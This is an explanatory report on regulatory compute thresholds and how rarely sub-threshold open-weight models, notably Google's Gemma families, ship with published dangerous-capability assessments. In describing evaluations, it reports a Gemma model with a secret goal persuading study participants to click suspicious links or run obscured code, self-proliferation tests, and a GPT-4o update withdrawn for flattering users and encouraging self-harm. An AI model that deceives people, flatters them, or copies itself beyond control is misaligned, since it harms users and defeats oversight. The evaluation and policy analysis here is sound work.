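# How often AI models below the regulatory compute thresholds are released with dangerous-capability assessments

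## Which models fall below the thresholds, and what counts as an assessment

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies requirements to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the company that built it. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as multiplications, used to make a model. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers above the thresholds must, with some exceptions, assess whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by attacking computer networks. This assessment is voluntary for developers below the thresholds.

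"Sub-threshold" here means an estimated training compute below the EU's 10^25 FLOP, because that is the lower of the two thresholds. Many of the models that people download are sub-threshold. These are open-weight models, which means the developer releases the trained parameters (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) and anyone can run the model on their own hardware, change it and pass it on. Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi are two such model families, each with several sizes or variants. A release normally comes with a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model's training, uses, tests and limits.

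### The European line

The EU's AI Act has two relevant categories, and the wider one, which contains the other, is the general-purpose AI model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's test for this category combines at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, and competence across a wide range of distinct tasks. The compute figure is only indicative. A model below it can still qualify if it is general enough, and one above it can be excluded if it does a single job such as weather modelling.

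Assessment duties begin with the narrower category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The official online text of *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this as an initial figure, chosen to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. The Commission can amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve. It had not done so by the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which marks every passage changed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, and has no such mark on Article 51.

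The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the top group. The criteria, which ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu reproduces from the Act's Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A small model with unusual abilities could therefore face the heavier duties. When planning a release, though, a developer can calculate its own compute but cannot predict a designation.

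*EU AI Act*, an unofficial digest, lists the duties of providers of general-purpose models above and below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All of them must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models above the threshold must also conduct model evaluations, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Providers give the technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, so the training summary is the main document outside readers can see for a model below the threshold.

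That summary can lack detail. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, scores these documents against the official template. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives Google's summary for a recent Gemma family 59.54% for transparency, a grade C. The summary lost points mostly for general answers where the template calls for specifics. For example, instead of listing large public datasets, Google wrote that its data spanned sectors such as education, government and law. AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) gives Microsoft's summary 33.3% for transparency, a D, and 24.54% for usefulness, an F. Microsoft left out whole sections, and when answering whether it had trained on public data, it wrote that it follows the laws on personal information. The template covers what went into a model, not what the model can do, so even a summary with a perfect score would give no information about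 weapons or hacking.

### Three state laws with nearly the same trigger

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a short transparency report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only a "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A start-up with less revenue could therefore exceed the compute threshold without having to report on biological or cyber risks.

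The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to take one of three forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
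- escape from the control of its developer or user

These correspond closely to the three domains safety researchers usually test: biology (often with chemistry), cyber and autonomy. The statute does not prescribe any particular test, method or pass mark. A large developer writes its own framework, sets capability thresholds in it, and reports against them. Each violation of the statute can cost it up to $1 million.

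New York's RAISE Act ended up with almost the same text, but its first version could have covered models well below 10^26 FLOP because it included distilled models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which passes on much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute.

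The legislature dropped the distillation clause when it repealed and replaced the article through New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which uses California's definition of a frontier model. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Senators have since introduced further bills, including New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), which would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, and a New York State Senate proposal for third-party verification. Both concern large frontier developers, so neither would cover a sub-threshold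 model.

Illinois is the third state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which began as SB 315, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but adds an audit. Under the version engrossed before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it met its obligations, including the one to follow its own framework, and must publish the report with redactions. The auditor need not run any capability test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers' disclosures to the state start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

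Few models are subject to any of these assessment duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is subject to the European duties but none of the American ones.

All three state laws identify a developer by its largest model, but they require developers to report assessments only for frontier models. A company that has trained a frontier model and also gives away a much smaller one must publish an assessment for the first but not the second. California's legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. It said it was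 waiting to avoid burdening those smaller companies. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must keep them on models "at the frontier", so this route is unlikely to extend the duty to smaller models.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers rarely publish a FLOP count. Outsiders can often approximate one from two numbers that developers do publish, with a standard rule of thumb:

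training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that make up the training text. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, or two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

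Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in 2025, has about 27 billion parameters, all of them active. The card for one compressed version, Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, gives 14 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little under a quarter of the EU threshold and about 2% of the American one. To reach 10^25 FLOP, Google would have needed about 62 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters, or about 119 billion parameters with the same data. The card also lists token counts for the three smaller sizes, and the same arithmetic gives the following.

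| Gemma 3 size | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 23% |
| 12B | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 9% |
| 4B | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1% |
| 1B | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.1% |

The 4B model's estimated training compute is just under 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and rounding in the parameter count could put it on either side. The 1B model is far below the threshold and may be exempt even from the documentation duties, unless regulators judge it general enough to count as a general-purpose model anyway.

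The estimate covers only the main training run, whereas the legal totals also include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for which the Gemma card gives no figure. The omission hardly matters for the 27B model, because the later stages would have to use more than three times the compute of the main run to push it over the EU threshold. But it could determine whether a model estimated at 8 or 9 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds that threshold. If a developer does not disclose its token count, people outside the company have to guess it to apply the formula, so they cannot be certain of the model's legal position.

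The formula counts only active parameters, so some very large models also fall below the thresholds, and a model's total parameter count is not enough to tell which side it is on. In a mixture-of-experts design, engineers divide much of the network into many smaller parts, called experts, and a routing component selects a few of them for each token. The other experts add nothing to the compute for that token. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for any given token, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only slightly more than the figure for Gemma 3 27B. If all trillion parameters were active, the result would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the EU threshold.

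### Capability tests and content-safety tests

A dangerous-capability assessment tests how much a model could contribute to severe harm through cyber attacks, biological or chemical weapons, or autonomous action. Content-safety testing checks whether a model refuses or avoids output that its developer disallows, such as hate speech or sexual material involving children. Developers often report both as "safety", so a reader who skims a model card can easily mistake one for the other.

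Cyber attacks illustrate the difference between content-safety tests and capability tests. In a content-safety test, an evaluator asks the model for code that would break into a company's server and records whether it refuses. In a capability test, the evaluator connects the same model to a practice network with known weaknesses, gives it a command line and several hours, and counts how many machines it takes over. A model that has learned to refuse requests it could fulfil can do very well on the first test and still be a competent attacker in the second. Conversely, a model that agrees to write the attack code may produce code that does not work.

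The distinction between refusal rates and capabilities matters for open-weight models because anyone who has the parameters can train the model a little further until it stops refusing. The refusal rate measured at release then no longer describes the model, but the measured capabilities remain.

The Gemma 3 card is a clear example of content-safety reporting. Google lists evaluations for child safety, content safety (harassment, violence and hate speech), and representational harms such as stereotyping. It reports that the models produced "minimal policy violations". Although Google says it ran the tests without safety filters to evaluate "capabilities and behaviors", its evaluators counted violations of a content policy. The card doesn't cover cyber, biology or autonomy.

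It does contain scores for general skills. The 27B base model scored 48.8 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 24.3 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Such scores give a rough idea of a model's ability, and a very weak model is unlikely to be a good hacker. But they are not a dangerous-capability assessment, because nobody designed the tests to resemble an attack or the steps towards a weapon.

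The value of an assessment also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or further training, to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a hacking exercise after one plain prompt might pass it with a debugger and twenty attempts. A low score means little unless the developer describes that effort, and it means more with a baseline, such as the score of an earlier model or of people working with only a search engine.

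### Four grades of reporting

Release documents range from no mention of dangerous-capability assessments to long technical appendices, so comparing them requires a scale. The scale below is specific to this reference. It has no legal standing, and no developer or regulator uses it. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Grade | What the release documents contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
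| 0 | Nothing on cyber, biology or autonomy | A section on toxicity and bias only |
| 1 | A claim without a result | "We evaluated the model for biological risk and found no concerns" |
| 2 | A result in at least one of the domains | "The model solved 4 of 40 hacking exercises" |
| 3 | Results with method and baseline and, for open weights, a test with safeguards weakened | The same exercises with the tools and number of attempts described, an earlier model's score for comparison, and a second run after the testers trained the refusals away |

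Grade 2 is the first grade that lets readers check a developer's claims, because later evidence can show that a reported number is wrong but can hardly be compared with the assurance given at grade 1. Grade 3 has an extra condition for open-weight models because users can easily remove refusals, so a developer that tested only the version with refusals intact has not tested what some users will run. The grades describe what the developer reported, not how dangerous the model is. A model with a grade of 3 may well be more dangerous than one with a grade of 0, and its developer may have tested it thoroughly for that reason.

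A grade covers everything a developer published with a release. The Gemma 3 card alone would earn a 0, but it refers to a technical report, which also counts.

A 0 also doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, because companies may keep results from the public. Google says in the same card that a team separate from the developers carries out "assurance evaluations" before release, keeps its prompts secret so that nobody can train towards them, and reports the results to an internal council. Outsiders cannot tell what those evaluations cover beyond the areas that the card names. In Europe, a provider may have described its tests in the technical documentation that it holds for the authorities. California allows even the largest developers to redact their published assessments to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A low grade therefore means that a person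 deciding whether to download the model had no result to go on, regardless of what the developer knew.

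## The published counts of how many releases report such tests

Several research groups have surveyed what AI developers disclose about testing, using different samples and different definitions of what counts. The survey closest to this report's question comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One family met all of the survey's four criteria for evaluation, and most met none.

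The four criteria, PE1 to PE4, are part of what Paskov and colleagues call proportional evaluation. They argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models that run on a company's own servers, miss risks specific to open weights. RAND's summary of the review does not define the four criteria, give a count for each, or name the family that met them all. "Most" of 37 means at least 19, so no more than 17 families can have met some of the criteria but not all.

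The figure of one in 37 (2.7%) is not the share of open-weight families released with a dangerous-capability assessment, because a developer could have published a score on a hacking exercise, which would earn a 2 on the reporting scale used here, and still have met none of the four criteria. The review is good evidence that evaluation designed for open weights is rare, but weaker evidence about how many developers published no capability result. That number could be well below the number that met none of the criteria.

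### Safeguards in ten widely downloaded families

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) surveyed a smaller and more popular group of models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose text model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. From each, they picked the 2025 release with the most downloads as of 15 October 2025. Where several sizes shared one set of documents, as with Alibaba's Qwen3, they counted the family once.

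The other nine were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GSAI-ML's Llada-8B. Neither Meta nor Mistral has a model on the list.

The researchers then searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard. For each, they recorded whether the documents contained no mention of it, one to three sentences about it, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. They measured only the amount of text and did not judge whether a safeguard worked.

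The documentation for six of the ten model families mentions curating the training data for safety. It has one to three sentences on this for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, a paragraph for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4, and a section for Granite 3.3. Only the gpt-oss documentation reports tests of a model after someone has tampered with it, for instance by training it to stop refusing. No family's documentation mentions any of the other three safeguards: training that makes a model resist tampering, release in stages, and methods for tracing copies of a model.

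This table is only indirect evidence on capability tests because it mostly records precautions. A developer can remove virology papers from the training data without measuring what the finished model knows about viruses. Another could publish a detailed hacking score and still be marked "no mention" in all five columns. The figure of six in ten therefore cannot be used as the rate of capability testing.

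The tampering column is more useful. For open-weight models, grade 3 on this reference's scale requires a test with weakened safeguards, so at most one of the ten families could reach it, assuming the coders missed nothing. The other nine could have any grade from 0 to 2.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They suggest the gaps may arise because developers do not use these techniques, use them without writing about it, or are waiting for methods that work. The last reason is somewhat persuasive for tampering tests, which have no agreed standard procedure. A single attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, but a thorough evaluation has to try many because a defence that holds against one attack can fail against another.

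The timing of such tests matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, in the same way, because it does not control the copies people have already downloaded.

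### How complete the reports are

A developer can report a test and still leave out so much that readers cannot interpret the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard to address this, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemistry and biology. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

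- the threat that the test relates to
- how the evaluators built and scored the test
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

STREAM rates the reporting of a test, not its quality, so a poor test with a full description would score well. One criterion, directly relevant to open-weight models, is that a developer should specify which safety mitigations were active during the test, because a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

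*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM. For most of the tests, two of them scored the reporting independently, and all three then settled the disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

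No report came close to meeting the whole standard. For its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met in at least one report, another 8 were only partly met in any report, and the remaining 7 were not met in any. None of the companies published a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified what results would have changed its conclusion.

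Two of the cases show that such details can affect whether a new model appears to have improved. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

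Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Even so, readers of Google's report would have learned that the model had improved, but not that it performed at about the level of experts.

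The sample cannot show how often models are tested, because it includes only reports that contained chemical or biological results. These reports were also among the most detailed available, and all three models were at the frontier when they came out. The scores are better read as showing good practice in 2025. The authors have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is more critical of the same three companies. Its main objection is that they report high scores on biology and hacking tests and then conclude that the model is safe, usually without explaining why. AI Lab Watch also argues that the companies put too little effort into elicitation and share too little for outsiders to tell how much they have underestimated their models' capabilities.

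Some omissions are deliberate. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts the details of biological evaluations into three tiers. Developers would publish information such as public benchmark results and a study's limitations, share detailed methods and full threat models only within trusted networks, and keep specific model vulnerabilities private. Concern about helping attackers can therefore explain why a report lacks detail better than it can explain why a developer reports no results at all.

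*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent survey of benchmarks of every kind, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside party supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

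Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score reported by only one party. In about half of the groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. These figures are not specific to dangerous-capability tests, but they make a grade 2 report less reassuring, because outsiders seldom check a published score.

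### What company rankings measure

Rankings of companies are easier to find than counts of releases. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. The risk assessment domain covers whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its elicitation, and whether it runs trials of how much a model helps people cause harm. It also covers outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

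Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai received an F. The reviewers could weight the six indicators as they saw fit, so an F does not prove that a company ran no capability tests. The institute also relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey.

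All four failing companies release open models. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair insofar as a ranking designed around closed services may reward controls that cannot work once people have the weights. It is less persuasive for capability tests, which a developer can run before releasing any model, open or closed.

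The index's main limitation for smaller models is that the Future of Life Institute graded risk assessment for each company's current flagship. Google DeepMind's C+ is therefore based on its flagship and cannot be applied to Gemma. The index also omits five of the ten organisations in Casper and colleagues' table, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another index, which scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. These are content-safety tests run by an outside party, so they don't add to a count of capability tests.

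### Counting developers, families, checkpoints or downloads

The share of releases with an assessment also depends on what counts as one release. A checkpoint is a single set of trained parameters that people can download, and one model family may include dozens of checkpoints. The table below shows an invented market with four developers and five families.

| Family | Published capability result | Checkpoints | Downloads |
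|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, first family | Yes | 2 | 60 million |
| Developer A, second family | No | 8 | 5 million |
| Developer B | No | 20 | 25 million |
| Developer C | No | 6 | 5 million |
| Developer D | Yes | 4 | 5 million |

The same facts produce very different rates:

- Two of four developers, or 50%, published a result for at least one family.
- One of four developers, or 25%, did so for every family.
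- Two of five families, or 40%, have a result.
- Six of 40 checkpoints, or 15%, belong to a family with a result.
- 65 million of 100 million downloads, or 65%, were of a family with a result.

Depending on the unit counted, 65% and 15% are both accurate figures, so supporters and critics of this market can each cite one that suits them. Families are the most sensible unit for studying what developers report, because a developer usually writes one set of documents for each family. Counting by downloads is a better guide to how many users have a result to consult, though it gives more weight to popular models.

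Real families vary at least as much as the invented ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) evaluated a set of models that included 90 built on a single Qwen3 base model and 42 built on the 1B version of Gemma 3. Casper and colleagues' method would treat these 132 models as two families. In a count of checkpoints, the status of 42 entries would depend on whether Google's documents are taken to cover every model built on Gemma.

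Weighting by use has a similar effect. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that, of the scientific papers in 2026 that used only one model family, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% used Meta's Llama and 0.8% used Mistral. If these were the only three families, counting families would give each a third of the weight, while weighting by papers would give Qwen about 70% and Mistral less than 3%. A new assessment from Mistral would then barely change the rate. Download figures could give a different balance, since research is only one kind of use.

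None of these surveys, as published or summarised, sorts its results by training compute. Paskov and colleagues selected families by open weights and release date, Casper and colleagues by downloads, and the Future of Life Institute largely by leaderboard position. Reuel and colleagues' records include parameter counts, which are not enough to estimate compute.

Some model families can be checked against the EU threshold individually. Every size of Gemma 3 in the earlier estimates is below it. Llada-8B has about 8 billion parameters and would have needed roughly 208 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, or 15 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 used. Undisclosed token counts would make any rate for sub-threshold models uncertain.

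## Google's Gemma

Google has released open-weight Gemma models since early 2024, with a technical report for each main generation. Its published testing for dangerous capabilities narrowed as the models improved. With Gemma 2, in 2024, Google published scores for hacking, autonomy and persuasion. With Gemma 3, in 2025, it published one finding on weapons knowledge and no score. With Gemma 4, in 2026, it published no dangerous-capability results, although this model is by far the most capable of the three.

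Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops both Gemma and Gemini, the company's closed flagship line. *Gemma* (2024) introduced the Gemma family as lightweight models built from the research behind Gemini.

### Gemma 2

Gemma 2 comes in sizes of about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the company trained the largest on 13 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the EU threshold.

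Google DeepMind tested the instruction-tuned versions, which it had trained further to follow requests and avoid disallowed output. It measured offensive cyber capabilities with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The table shows how many exercises each model solved. CodeGemma is a programming variant of the first Gemma generation.

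| Model | InterCode-CTF | Google's own exercises | Exercises based on Hack the Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 12 of 76 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 of 76 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 of 76 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 of 76 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Gemma 2 27B did better than Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the easiest set and worse on the next one. Google DeepMind left out the InterCode exercises that need internet access, for security reasons, and warns that its scores are therefore not comparable with InterCode scores published by others.

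A separate test measured whether Gemma 2 27B could spot vulnerabilities in code. The model answered between 50% and 72% of the questions correctly on each of five multiple-choice datasets, and Google DeepMind judged its performance close to chance on three of them.

The autonomy tests covered self-proliferation, the ability of a model to set up copies of itself or other agents on new machines and acquire the computing power to keep them running. Gemma 2 attempted ten challenges, such as installing an open-source language model on a cloud server, and failed them all, including the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored zero out of ten, so the evaluators used two finer measures, both of which placed Gemma 2 between the two Gemini models. Gemma 2 reached 22 of 45 intermediate milestones, against 16 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.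 To finish every task, Gemma 2 would have needed 12,462 bits of information from a human expert, compared with 13,026 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind also recruited people online for four studies of persuasion:

- After a role-played chat between old friends, 80% of participants felt a personal connection with Gemma 2.
- When the model had a secret goal, it persuaded 34% of participants to click a suspicious link and 11% to run obscured code. Google DeepMind thinks that the trusted setting of a study made this easier.
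- The model had no significant effect on how much of a £20 bonus people would give to charity.
- Human persuaders shifted beliefs 23 percentage points towards a wrong answer on average, while Gemma 2's effect was indistinguishable from zero.

Google DeepMind published the least evidence on weapons. It tested the models' knowledge relevant to biological, radiological and nuclear risks with its own multiple-choice questions, and their knowledge of chemical hazards with a set that outside researchers had developed. It reports only that the models' knowledge in these domains is "low". It gives no score or baseline, so readers cannot check that judgement or compare it with a later model's result.

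Gemma 2 earns a grade of 2, though it comes close to a 3. Google DeepMind gives baselines and refers to an earlier paper for the full method, but it reports no test with weakened safeguards and no count of refusals. These omissions matter more because Google also publishes the pre-trained versions of its Gemma models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to refuse. A user who wants a Gemma model without refusals can start from those weights.

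In 2024, and again for Gemma 3, Google DeepMind also argued that the release would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. This is a reasonable way to think about the added risk of a single release, but it requires someone to have measured what those other models can do. Each release that relies on the argument also adds another model for the next developer to cite.

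### Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n

Google did less testing for Gemma 3, released in March 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the company now uses the heuristic that thorough tests of a stronger model are often enough to provide assurance about weaker ones. It therefore ran a "streamlined" set of evaluations and reserved in-depth dangerous-capability assessments for models that might present a heightened risk. This approach saves effort, but its reliability depends on how similar the two models are.

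Google DeepMind does not name the more capable model whose tests were meant to cover Gemma 3. It could be Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose hacking and self-proliferation scores appear in the Gemma 2 report, though Google DeepMind describes Gemma 3 27B as comparable to that model across benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Pro would fit better, since it outscored Gemma 3 27B on nearly every benchmark in the Gemma 3 report. The safety section of that report has no dangerous-capability scores for either Gemini model.

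Google made one exception to the streamlined approach. It repeated the tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge because Gemma 3 performed better than Gemma 2 on science and mathematics. The 27B model's score rose from 34.3% to 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, and from 55.6% to 89.0% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

Google DeepMind again reports, without giving a number, that the models' weapons-related knowledge is low. A reader therefore cannot tell whether it had increased since Gemma 2, which was the reason for running the test. The report gives no results for hacking or self-proliferation, even though the 27B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had risen from 20.4% to 29.7%.

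Gemma 3 earns a 1 because the technical report adds a claim and a description of the test to what the model card contains, but no result. In the same report, Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody can reverse a release of weights and that this calls for rigorous risk assessment. A few lines later it says that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing", and it does not reconcile the two positions.

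Gemma 3n, a version for phones and other small devices, followed in 2025. Google's *Gemma 3n model card* gives about 11 trillion training tokens and effective sizes of 2 and 4 billion parameters, which puts the larger one at roughly 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, under 3% of the EU threshold. The card lists child safety, content safety and representational harms as its evaluation categories, and on those alone Gemma 3n would score 0. The lack of dangerous-capability tests is easier to defend here because the two sizes scored 24.8% and 23.7% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as guessing among four options.

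### Gemma 4

The reasons for testing less are much weaker for Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published that July, describes models with effective sizes from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, including a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 3.8 billion active parameters. It gives no token count, so outsiders cannot calculate the training compute. To reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Google would have had to train the 31B model on about 54 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as it used for Gemma 3 27B. The model is therefore probably below the threshold, though Google has not disclosed the compute used in later training stages either.

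Google DeepMind compares the new models with Gemma 3 27B in the model card. The table below adds one row from the technical report, for Terminal-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks through a computer's command line.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B (2.3B effective) | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 110 | 633 | 2150 |
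| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 4.0% | 3.0% | 36.0% |

The scores are not fully comparable, because Gemma 4 has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Gemma 3 scores were obtained without one, according to the model card. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra computation during use rather than from the parameters. This makes little difference to a risk assessment, because anyone who downloads Gemma 4 can switch the thinking mode on. However, the compute thresholds count only the computation used to make a model, so they largely fail to capture this source of ability.

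These benchmarks cover science knowledge, programming and command-line work, the general skills that the weapons, hacking and self-proliferation tests for Gemma 2 drew on, but none of them is a dangerous-capability test. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B on several of the benchmarks, with about a tenth of the parameters.

In both the card and the report, Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as its Gemini models. The categories it lists all concern content: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as promoting suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. "Dangerous content" includes instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, so some of the prompts may have concerned weapons or hacking, but Google DeepMind evaluated the answers against its content policies. It reports "minimal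 policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but neither document gives a violation rate.

Neither document reports chemical or biological benchmark results for Gemma 4, or says that Google ran such tests. Read literally, the comparison with Gemini would imply that it did, since Google has published such results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the phrase could equally refer to the content-safety tests that the two families share.

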